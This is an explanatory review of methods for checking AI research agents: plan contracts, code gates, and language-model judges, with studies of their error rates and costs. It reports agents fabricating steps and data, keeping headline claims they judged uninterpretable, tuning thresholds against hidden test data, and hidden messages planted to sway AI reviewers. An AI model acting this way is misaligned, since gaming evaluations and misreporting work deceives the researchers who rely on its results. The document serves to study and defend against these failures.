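Suppose two teams submit identical reports, each openly stating that it covers 20 stations and finds a mean trend of 0.23. The first team's plan required 24 stations, while the second team's plan accepted any number above 15, so only the second team followed its plan. A checker that sees only the report must accept both with the same probability *q*. It is then right about the second team with probability *q* and about the first with probability 1 − *q*, which average to one half for any *q*. Using a better language model as the checker does not improve this average, though the model may correctly abstain.

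The first premise requires that nothing in the package reveals the plan. Real packages often contain traces of it, such as a configuration file with 24 station names or a log of four failed downloads, and a careful reader could use them to notice that the study differs from the plan. But if the agent wrote or edited those files, they are no more reliable than the rest of its account. Adding a protected copy of the plan would solve this problem, and the checker would then be comparing the study with a contract.

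The second premise concerns whether a result is eligible under a plan, not whether it is true. One could reasonably argue that the same twenty records support 0.23 equally well whichever team analysed them, if the stations dropped out for reasons unrelated to their trends. But if the first team's agent discarded four stations after seeing that they had warmed slowly, the selection biases the result, and comparing the study with the plan reveals that a selection took place. Waks and Glocker limit their claim to whether a study followed its plan.

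The third premise is hard to dispute, but the conclusion is weaker in practice than it sounds, because a checker can use general knowledge of what plans require. If 95% of plans for a certain kind of study demand a control group, a checker that rejects every study without one will be right 95% of the time. It will still wrongly reject the studies whose plans didn't demand one, and it can't identify which those are.

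The argument doesn't apply to contradictions inside the package, such as a file whose digest differs from the recorded one or a report on one country that claims a global trend. The package already contains the evidence the checker needs to find these faults. In such cases, the contract adds an agreed limit on the claim and the power to block it.

### Eight planted faults and eighteen judges

Waks and Glocker illustrated this with eight pairs of study packages that they wrote themselves. One package in each pair was clean and the other contained a planted fault. A program with access to the approved plans blocked all eight faulty packages and none of the clean ones.

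Eighteen language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then judged each package separately, without the approved plan. This gave 144 judgements of faulty packages and 144 of clean ones.

| Package | Reported a fault | Called it clean | Abstained | Technical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 104 | 0 | 32 | 8 |
| Clean | 1 | 74 | 63 | 6 |

Nearly all the missed faults were of two kinds:

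| Planted fault | Models that reported it (of 18) |
|---|---|
| The settings no longer match the approved version | 18 |
| The compared methods get unequal seeds, training or stopping rules | 17 |
| The claim extends beyond the internal data | 17 |
| The package lacks files needed to reconstruct the study | 17 |
| The workload differs from the approved one | 16 |
| A file doesn't match its recorded digest | 16 |
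| The split between training and test data is missing | 2 |
| A required file of metrics is missing | 1 |

The models reported the first six faults in 101 of 108 judgements, but the two omissions in only 3 of 36. This fits the identical-packages argument, because a missing file is a fault only if somebody required it.

The program had advantages over the language models, however, and Waks and Glocker don't present the comparison as a fair contest. The program had the approved plan, and for each pair it applied a rule written for the fault planted there, while the models had to look for any defect. The models' prompt listed all eight kinds of defect, but it also included the warning that "absence of evidence is not evidence of a defect" and an instruction to abstain if the package didn't contain enough information. Many abstentions may therefore have been correct, and no model classified a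 faulty package as clean.

The program's perfect score mainly shows that eight rules detect the eight faults they were written for. A fair test would give both kinds of checker the same plan, use faults that the rule-writers had never seen, and include legitimate changes of plan to measure false rejections. Waks and Glocker propose such a test but haven't run it, so nobody knows how much of the program's advantage comes from having the plan and how much from the tailor-made rules. A language model given the plan might do as well.

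### Brain Researcher's two gates

Chen and colleagues built Brain Researcher, a harness for brain-imaging studies with one gate before the analysis and another after it.

The software compares the plan with rules from the field before a researcher approves, changes or rejects it at the first gate. Some violations stop the study, such as not listing which people belong to the training and test groups in a prediction study. Others produce a warning and require an extra analysis or a caveat. A *commitment card* then records the question, the permitted analyses and the criteria for success and failure, along with a digest that reveals later changes. For the sample card in the paper, the team kept the digest in its own version-control system, so no outside party could confirm its date.

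The second gate examines the plan, logs and output files, and doesn't rely on the agent's conversation alone. It blocks a result if, for instance, the agent used test data to choose the model's inputs, and it warns about a missing random seed. Each claim in the reported studies ends in one of six states:

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Accepted | It holds in most of the permitted analyses, and no single defensible choice reverses it |
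| Qualified | It holds only under stated conditions |
| Revised | A check failed, and a redesigned study passed the same rules |
| Blocked | Too little data or a flaw in the design keeps the result exploratory |
| Rejected | It failed the test that applied to it |
| Deferred | It passed the internal checks but still needs, for example, an outside replication |

In a study of 138 people on cocaine use and brain connectivity, all five planned hypotheses failed across 36 versions of the analysis. The agent also screened all 70 combinations of brain network and outcome. None remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and the gate prevented the search from counting as confirmation. In another study, an agent proposed an explanation for cultural differences in brain activity. The gate blocked it because each group contained only 6 to 8 study entries, below the recommended minimum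 of 17.

The gate missed an error in a third study, which tested whether people with schizophrenia differ from other people more in the connections between brain networks than in those within them. After a server fault, a general-purpose coding agent took over and counted every statistically significant result as support for the hypothesis, including those in the opposite direction. This made support look almost universal. A person found the mistake by reading the code, the output files and a plot of the results.

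When the direction of the hypothesis was taken into account, 12 of 24 distinct comparisons supported it. The hypothesis held in every comparison that used either of two common correlation measures, and in none that used the other two measures of connectivity. The claim became "qualified". The collaborators had stated the direction in advance, but there had been no check of the scoring code against it. The developers have since added a check that the scoring rule matches the direction of the hypothesis.

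None of these three studies had a sealed commitment card. The hypotheses came from the collaborators' own protocols, and in the schizophrenia study Brain Researcher audited an analysis that was already complete. Chen and colleagues demonstrate the full procedure on one public example, sealing the plan before the run.

They also tested the second gate's judgement on 60 short written cases. It accepted none of the 16 invalid analyses and blocked none of the 5 valid ones. The other 39 called for a warning. The gate gave the expected verdict in 53 of the 60 cases, and in the other seven it confused a block with a warning. With no failures in *n* cases, a rough upper limit on the failure rate is 3/*n* (at 95% confidence), so the gate might still accept up to 19% of invalid analyses like these. Five valid cases are too few to say much about how often it wrongly blocks a study.

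The cases also come from the same source as the gate's rules, and the developers assembled them after adding the check on direction. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as a measure of internal consistency, not as the error rate in real research. They add that a label such as "reviewed" could discourage people from looking for errors the rules don't cover, but they didn't test this.

### Does a fixed plan prevent discovery?

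An agent is useful partly because it can react to what it finds. If it has to follow a plan fixed on the first day, it may spend a week completing an experiment even though results from the first hour showed it was pointless.

Waks and Glocker reply that the contract should fix the rules for changing the study's course but not the course itself. The adaptation policy can state which settings the agent may search, when it may stop early and how it may add or remove runs. To go beyond these limits, the agent can ask for an amendment or continue in a separate exploratory study, whose claims have a lower status.

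This answers the objection if somebody can write a good policy in advance. A narrow policy requires the agent to return for approval every few hours, while a very broad one allows the search for a favourable starting year described at the start of this section. So far the prototype enforces only the rules on admitting and retrying runs, which Waks and Glocker have tested in a single integration test. Early stopping and most other kinds of adaptation have been described but not yet implemented.

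Brain Researcher reports some practical experience with a simpler rule, that a result may determine the next study but may not alter the current one. In one project, an agent examined how an AI model of brain responses represents six categories of sound. It compared all 15 pairs of categories, and the researcher chose speech and tools for further study. That pair ranked third, but its pattern was more consistent than that of the top-ranked pair. Before anyone analysed new sounds, the researcher fixed the prediction that the model's later layers would bring the two categories closer together.

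The prediction held in 11 of 12 comparisons with new sounds from the same four collections. It also held in three of four new collections, but the planned statistical test didn't support it there (*p* = 0.396 after correction for multiple tests). Because the plan specified the test in advance, Chen and colleagues had to record the outcome as inconclusive.

In another project, the agent had 116 slots for testing ways to predict people's cognitive scores from brain scans. Twelve runs failed for technical reasons. A later recovery run filled those gaps but did not replace the original entry in the record, which lists 104 results out of 116 and a protocol violation.

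If developers reward an agent for the number of claims that pass, contracts also let it look good by proposing narrow studies that are almost certain to succeed. Waks and Glocker therefore want tests of contracts to hold the task and the required claim fixed, and to measure scientific usefulness separately.

### Searching for analyses that would break the claim

A plan can be complete, public and faithfully followed, yet contain only analyses that are likely to support the claim. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, propose a *falsification-first* standard for studies that analyse existing data. Under this standard, the agent would mainly look for ways the claim could fail, and the report would be incomplete without the agent's best attempt to refute the claim.

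Two agents received data from the same US health survey, from 2017–2018. One had to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no such link. Both had to make defensible choices about which people to include and which other factors to adjust for, and both succeeded.

| Instruction | Change in depression score per 10 nmol/L of vitamin D | 95% confidence interval |
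|---|---|---|
| Find a link | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 |
| Find no link | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 |

(The second agent reported its result per 1 nmol/L, so the table multiplies it by ten.) The two results conflict less than their headlines suggest. The second agent's interval is wide enough to include the first agent's −0.045, so the second analysis failed to detect the link but didn't rule it out. The experiment shows that an agent asked for a particular conclusion can reach it by respectable steps, but not how often agents steer toward a conclusion without being asked.

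Fa and Culjak argue that researchers used to skip attempts at refutation because each one took time. An agent that can produce a supporting analysis with almost no effort can produce a critical one just as easily, so omitting the critical one is harder to excuse. They suggest that journals require a runnable analysis with each submission and encourage reviewers to have an agent try to refute the paper's main claim.

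They cite POPPER, a system by Huang and colleagues (2025) in which agents design a series of tests for a hypothesis, as evidence that this is feasible. Running many tests and stopping at the first success would normally produce false discoveries. POPPER avoids this by converting each test result into an *e-value*, a number that averages at most 1 if there is no real effect, whatever the earlier tests showed. The system can then multiply the e-values as it goes. If there is no effect, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%. Three tests with e-values of 4, 2 and 3 give 24, which passes that threshold.

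This guarantee covers errors caused by chance, but not those caused by a badly chosen test. In one of POPPER's false positives, an agent found a real statistical association for a gene in one type of white blood cell and took it as evidence of regulation that may not exist. Fa and Culjak conclude that reanalysing existing data can't replace an experiment designed to separate two explanations. They would treat an agent's finding as a hypothesis until such an experiment confirms it.

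The agent could also choose weak tests, or run ten tests and report only the three that its claim passed. A study contract can prevent such selective reporting by listing the critical analyses in the expected-run manifest, so that the ledger has to account for each one. The person who approves the plan can also add stronger tests. For the weather stations, these might include repeating the calculation with one station left out at a time, trying other starting years, and comparing the result with published trends from nearby stations. In fault C, that comparison would show a reported trend of 0.36 where nearby stations had warmed by about 0.20.

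## How far a second model can be trusted as the checker

Comparing 0.36 with the trends of nearby stations is easy, but a gate written as code makes only the comparisons its author thought of. A second language model can read the report, script and log and look for faults that nobody listed beforehand. Researchers usually call a model in this role a *judge*, or an *auditor* if it investigates the files itself.

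Whether such a check is compliance-independent depends partly on the harness. The agent can't skip or override the check if the harness starts the judge, gives it records that the agent can't edit, and withholds the result when the judge objects. The standard is less secure because it now relies on the second model instead of the first. The judge decides what the developer's instructions mean in each case, much as the agent did with "do not invent data".

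### Context, model, evidence and incentives

A judge can be separate from the agent in *context*, meaning it starts a new conversation. Because it hasn't read the agent's reasons for treating 20 stations as 24, those reasons can't influence it. This separation is easy to arrange, but the judge may still be the same model with the same blind spots, as in Afoud and Wu's pilot.

A different model may be a better checker than the one that produced the analysis. Fa and Culjak instead propose that the agent that produced an analysis also act as its critic, which changes the instructions but not the model. Such a critic can find real objections with little effort, but its failure to find any is weak evidence that there are none.

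The judge also needs separate evidence, because a false statement in the agent's account can mislead a judge that reads nothing else. That account can also contain instructions to the judge. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) cites a report that researchers have hidden messages in their papers to influence AI reviewers, and an experiment in which such messages worked well.

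Finally, a judge can have the same *incentives* as the agent it checks. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that run machine-learning experiments and write papers. Each has an internal judge that chooses which experiment to pursue or report. The judge should ignore scores on the test data when choosing, because picking the best of many test scores inflates the result. The researchers gave the judges sets of five candidate studies and reversed the order of the test scores, so that the weakest candidate in training and validation had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 then chose that candidate in 49% of 200 trials, compared with none before the reversal. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. These judges favoured results that looked good, as an agent under pressure to succeed would.

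A harness also has to make the agent act on a critic's objections. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 800 runs in which eight agents each attempted 100 research tasks. In 82.5% of the runs, the agent identified a serious flaw while reviewing its own work and then reported its conclusion unchanged. One agent found that its simple forecasting model beat a neural network by 22.4%. It wrote in its review that the neural network was almost certainly broken and called the headline finding "uninterpretable", but its abstract still opened with the 22.4% figure. A harness could have withheld the report until the agent changed either the result or the claim.

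### Why several judges can be wrong together

A laboratory might use several judges and trust a result if most of them approve it. This works best if the judges make mistakes on different items. Suppose two judges are each wrong a fraction *p* of the time, and their errors have a correlation *ρ*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The chance that both are wrong about the same item is

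*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If the first model and the checker are each wrong on 8% of items and their errors are uncorrelated, both are wrong on about 0.6% of items. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on about 4.8%.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.56 between three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The models decided which of two responses was better, in cases where people or datasets had already supplied the accepted answer. They were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

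The researchers express this loss as an effective number of judges,

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the actual number and *ρ* is the average correlation. The three leading models count as about 1.4 independent judges. A panel of ten, made from five smaller open-weight models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and counts as about 3.5. Treating all their votes as independent can make a difference between two systems look statistically significant when it isn't. In one subject area, this happened in 28% of samples of 100 items.

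The effective number measures how much the votes reduce random variation, not how accurate the panel is. Adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones raised it from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of the same 400 items, compared with 93.3% for the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok.

Some of the shared errors may actually be correct answers. If the accepted answer to an item is wrong, every judge that gets the item right is counted as making the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues randomly reversed up to 10% of the accepted answers, and the correlation among the ten open-weight judges hardly changed. That result doesn't rule out the problem for the leading models, which make so few errors that a handful of wrong accepted answers could account for a larger share of them.

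However, other work supports the same conclusion. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between more accurate models, and between models that share a developer or a base architecture. In the newer study, by contrast, the correlation was almost the same for leading models from different companies (0.42) as for models from one company (0.40), so choosing a judge from another company may help less than it once did.

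A second judge may not help much, even if it is a different kind of model from the first. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that ordinary language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper, faster type of judge. The cause could be shared training or instructions that left the same convention unstated, but the data can't distinguish between them.

None of these experiments measured errors in audits of scientific work. For the weather stations, a second and a third model may make the same assumption as the agent, for instance that a file of temperatures is in Celsius.

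### The same projects with and without their logs

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah also tested how well a judge can find faults in a finished paper. They built a set of 200 projects from the two systems for each of four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data into the training, misusing a metric, and reporting only the runs with the best test results. Half of the projects in each set had the fault. Where a fault was rare or absent in the systems' own work, they planted it by hand and changed the logs to match.

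Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged each project under two conditions, once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code as well.

| Fault | Caught, paper alone | Wrongly flagged, paper alone | Caught, with logs and code | Wrongly flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data in training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused metric | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
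| Selective reporting | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| **All** | 47.0% | 44.3% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

The judge's verdicts were right 51.4% of the time when it saw only the paper, hardly better than a coin toss, and 74.0% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. Even then, it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects, and the extra evidence didn't reduce false alarms for selective reporting.

Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old and fairly small model, so a current judge should do better. The experiment may overstate how useful the logs are, because the researchers made sure that each planted fault left a trace in them. The judge also received the logs and the code together, so the experiment can't show which helped more.

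In another experiment, the researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the labels in a test set, so an honest method should score no more than about 80% or 70%. In five of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the supplied data or made its own, and in four of those it reported scores between 97% and 100%. Some of the papers didn't mention the change of data. A judge that read such a paper would see an excellent result and would need the code to find out where the data came from.

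*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that AI reviewers do badly when somebody sets out to fool them. GPT-5 wrote papers about experiments that never took place, using tactics such as exaggerated gains, flattering comparisons and elaborate statistics. Three OpenAI models of the time were given only the papers to review, and they accepted up to 82% of them under a threshold based on 200 real conference submissions. The reviewers often raised concerns about integrity but still gave the paper an accepting score. When told to look for fabrication, they detected it barely better than chance. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so 82% is not a current rate.

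Jiang and colleagues also prove that the chance of a wrong verdict falls exponentially as independent reviewers join the panel. The proof treats the verdict that the reviewers would reach on average as correct, so if they tend to accept a polished fabrication, a larger panel is more likely to accept it.

### Full marks for an invented step

Fei and colleagues describe a case in which a judge accepted a fabrication that the run's files would have exposed. An agent using DeepSeek V4 Pro had compared two historical texts on heredity and environment. Its report described a robustness check based on a catalogue of 30 passages from one text and 14 from the other, but the code contained no such catalogue, only two short lists of features with scores the agent had typed in. The report also said the agent had worked from the full texts, although the download had been incomplete. The judge scored the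 report without comparing it with the code, and gave it the maximum score of 1.0 on every measure.

For their main analysis, Fei and colleagues used a judge that could open the code, logs and data files and run programs. They compared it with a judge that read only the transcript, in a single pass. Both used Claude Opus 5. On 50 runs that three experts had labelled, the transcript-only judge found 63.5% of the failures and the judge with file access found 80.7%. The experts agreed with 70.2% of the failures reported by the first and 85.4% of those reported by the second.

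The second judge also followed a detailed rubric, and software sent its analysis back if it was too vague or incomplete. The files therefore explain only part of its better performance. But no rubric would have shown the first judge that the catalogue of 30 passages was missing from the code.

### Twenty-five false claims out of fifty

*DiscoveryAgent* reports a test that varied only the evidence available to the auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The developers took 50 claims from a research run on classifying variable stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. The auditor had to find the false claims. The developers repeated this with five different selections of claims.

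The test uses the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The auditor scored 0.965 with the full record of the research and 0.268 with only the report. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.667, so the auditor must have missed most of the false ones when it had only the report.

The organisation of the records also affected how well auditors did. When the developers ran the same test on two other research agents with less orderly records, auditors did worse. In one case, a report overstated a dataset's coverage as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the relevant summary pointed to another file for the true value. In another case, a report left out a warning that the agent had used the same validation data to choose and evaluate its model. All three auditors missed this, because the evidence was spread over several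 experiments.

Every false claim in this test contradicted something in the record. The developers therefore point out that the scores measure how well auditors find errors in a record, not whether the science is correct. This kind of test doesn't cover errors like fault C.

A small trial with people had a similar result. Eight reviewers had an hour to find planted errors in a paper, using the paper and its code. Four also had the full record and an audit agent that could search it. These four found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, while the other four found 0.25. Four people per group is very few, and the trial can't separate the benefit of the agent from that of the record. The reviewers didn't simply accept what the agent told them. When one pointed to evidence in a figure, the agent withdrew a mistaken objection.

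### A judge at the weather stations

The five station faults show what a judge has to work with in each case.

| Fault | What the report alone offers | What the code, data and log add |
|---|---|---|
| A: four random series | A plausible 0.23 for 24 stations | Four failed downloads and a call to a random-number generator |
| B: four stations dropped | The same plausible 0.23 | Four failed downloads and an average over 20 series |
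| C: Fahrenheit read as Celsius | 0.36, which a judge might find high | Annual means of about 50, which the script treats as °C |
| D: value typed in after a crash | A plausible 0.21 | An error message, and no calculation that gives 0.21 |
| E: first and last years only | A plausible 0.26 and a correct description of line fitting | A script that never fits a line |

A judge that sees only the report has almost no reason to object except in fault C, and even there 0.36 may be a real local trend. The last column lists what a judge could notice, though it may miss these things. Fault C is where a judge has the biggest advantage over the gate that counts downloads, because it might recognise that no station has an annual mean of 50 °C without a written rule about units.

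As with the other checks, the benefit disappears if the agent writes the log. A judge that reads the code but not the data might accept a comment such as "already converted to Celsius". A judge that hasn't seen the approved plan will usually miss omissions that matter only under that plan, as in Waks and Glocker's diagnostic.

### Near-perfect recall, and judges that won't decide

Models have quickly become better at finding errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) introduces CRED, a classification of errors in economic studies of government policy, and a benchmark based on it. The benchmark measures the share of errors that models find when each paper contains a single planted error. About eighteen months before the September 2026 report, the first "reasoning" models found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026, the best models found five in six. In July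 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness found 99%.

The 99% recall figure has several limits. Recall falls when a paper contains more than one error, and bad papers often do. The models' stated confidence is too unreliable to decide which papers a person can safely leave unread. The benchmark covers only the kinds of error in the CRED classification. Recall also has to be weighed against false alarms, because a judge that objected to everything would have perfect recall. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision with an older model, Codex 5.5, so these results don't show how many false alarms accompany the 99%.

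*Propose, Critique, Falsify* examined the opposite risk, that judges accept false claims. It tested five language models in a pipeline where agents propose, criticise and try to refute scientific claims, and measured the *false discovery rate*, the share of accepted claims that are false. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o often answered "uncertain" instead of giving a verdict. In many conditions they accepted no claims, so the rate was undefined (zero divided by zero), and a harness that fails closed would block all the work.

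GPT-5.4 accepted nearly every claim and had a false discovery rate of 0.75. If a judge accepts every claim, its false discovery rate equals the share of those claims that are false, so this number depends heavily on the mix of claims in the test. The direction of a model's errors still matters, because replacing one model with another could turn a checker that rejects nearly every claim into one that accepts nearly all of them. Repeated self-refinement also raised the false discovery rate for every model in the study, which counts against the proposal that an agent should be its own critic.

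### The DREAMS judge: 83 fakes and 62 legitimate results

The developers of the DREAMS agents for materials simulation counted both kinds of error. According to the University of Michigan's page on the project, they wrote 145 cases based on real runs, 62 legitimate and 83 fake. Some fakes contained a number with no source or a setting borrowed from an unrelated calculation. Others confidently defended a chemically wrong value, which a comparison of numbers can't detect. Five models judged each case three times, and the majority verdict counted.

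| Judge | Fakes approved (of 83) | Legitimate results flagged (of 62) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 8 |

Sonnet 4.5 did worse than Fable 5 in both columns. The choice between Fable 5 and Sonnet 4.6 depends on how many more false alarms are acceptable to catch one more fake. FabScore's developers faced a similar choice between two coding agents.

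The judge's error rates on new work are probably higher than these, because its developers adjusted its rules on the same 145 cases. They kept a change only if it fixed the cases it was meant to fix without spoiling others. They also required each fix to work on several models, which guards against rules that suit only one model but not against rules that suit only these cases. They read every disagreement between the judge and the labels by hand, and often concluded that the test case was at fault. That is sensible when building a test, but if they checked only disagreements, they would have missed cases where the judge and the label were both wrong.

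### A thousand results, fifty of them bad

More than half of the DREAMS cases were fakes. In a laboratory where most results are sound, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more wrong flags than right ones. Let *b* be the share of results that are bad, *c* the share of bad results that the judge catches, and *f* the share of good results that it flags. The share of flags that are correct is

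*bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Suppose a laboratory produces 1,000 results, of which 50 are bad. Fable 5 caught 80 of 83 fakes, so at that rate it would catch about 48 of the 50. It also flagged 1 of 62 legitimate cases, so it would wrongly flag about 15 of the 950 good results. About 48 of its roughly 63 flags, or 76%, would therefore be correct. The table gives the same calculation for Sonnet 4.6 and for the judge that Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested.

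| Judge | Bad results caught (of 50) | Good results flagged (of 950) | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAMS, Fable 5 | 48 | 15 | 76% |
| DREAMS, Sonnet 4.6 | 49 | 153 | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, paper, logs and code | 39 | 285 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, paper alone | 24 | 421 | 5% |

The DREAMS judges and Gemini looked for different faults, so the table doesn't rank the models. The last row shows that a judge with no useful evidence does no better than picking results at random, since 5% of all the results are bad anyway.

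Sonnet 4.6 catches about one more bad result than Fable 5 but wrongly flags about 138 more good ones. That may be worthwhile if the result will guide an expensive experiment, but it is hard to justify for a routine calculation. People who see mostly false alarms may also stop reading the alarms carefully. Kaynar and colleagues redesigned their Monitor after a third of an early version's objections were to correct answers.

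The 76% is uncertain because it rests on a single false alarm in 62 cases. A 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate extends to 8.7%. At that rate, Fable 5 would flag about 82 of the 950 good results, and only 37% of its flags would be correct.

### Ten attempts to pass the same judge

These figures assume that the judge sees each result once. Many harnesses return the judge's objection to the agent and let it try again. If a bad result has a 3/83 chance of passing each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is

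1 − (1 − 3/83)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 31%.

For three attempts it is about 10%, and for twenty it is about 52%.

Attempts are seldom independent, so the true figure may be lower or higher. If the agent resubmits the same work unchanged, the judge will probably object again for the same reason. In the extreme case, some fakes always pass and the rest never do, so ten attempts succeed no more often than one, about 3.6% of the time. But if each objection tells the agent what to change, later attempts may be more likely to pass than the first. The agent might correct the fault or only hide it, for example by deleting the script comment that mentions random values.

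In one of the runs that Fei and colleagues examined, an agent using GLM-5.2 tuned its results against an ordinary scoring program. It had trained a classifier that needed a threshold for each of three datasets. It then wrote a script that submitted different thresholds to the evaluation service, 128 submissions in all according to the log, and kept those that scored best on the hidden test data. The classifier itself was legitimate, but much of its reported advantage came from fitting the thresholds to the test. The run still passed the benchmark's validity check.

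A language model is at least as vulnerable to this, because rewording alone can change its verdict. The fabricated papers in *BadScientist* were written without feedback from the reviewers they fooled, so the experiment doesn't show how much better an agent could do with repeated attempts.

A harness can limit the number of attempts, but it has to count them for each research question, or an agent that can start a new run could reset the count. The failed attempts kept with the frozen outputs can show whether the last revision changed the analysis or only its description. A harness can also use one judge for feedback and a second for the final decision, and never show the agent the second judge's objections. The two judges' shared blind spots remain, but the agent can't learn the weaknesses particular to the second. However, an honest agent gets no explanation when the final judge rejects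 good work.

### What a judge costs

In one DREAMS run, the judge used about 10% of the tokens (515,887 of 4,990,911). Providers usually charge for language models by the token, a unit of text, but the judge's share of the bill may differ, because output tokens cost more than input tokens and the judge may be a different model. Taking the majority of three judgements, as in the test with 145 cases, costs more. If the figure for this run covers a single judgement, three would raise the judge's share of tokens to about 26%.

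A judge that opens files and runs code can cost much more than one that only reads a report. Fei and colleagues normally allowed theirs up to 90 minutes per run. At that limit, judging all 800 runs would take 1,200 hours. But Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott estimate that the lowest cost of finding half of the planted errors in their benchmark fell by a factor of about 90 in a year.

Falling prices don't reduce the time people spend investigating flags. If each flag takes half an hour, Fable 5's 64 flags per 1,000 results take 32 hours and Sonnet 4.6's 203 take 101.5.

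Running the code-based gates first saves tokens because the judge doesn't have to check results the gates have already blocked, but it also makes the judge's flags less reliable. Suppose the gates block 40 of the 50 bad results and none of the good ones. If Fable 5 still catches the same share of the remaining ten, it flags about 10 bad results and the same 15 good ones, so only 39% of its flags are correct, compared with 76% without the gates. The remaining ten are also likely to be harder to detect because they passed all the gates.
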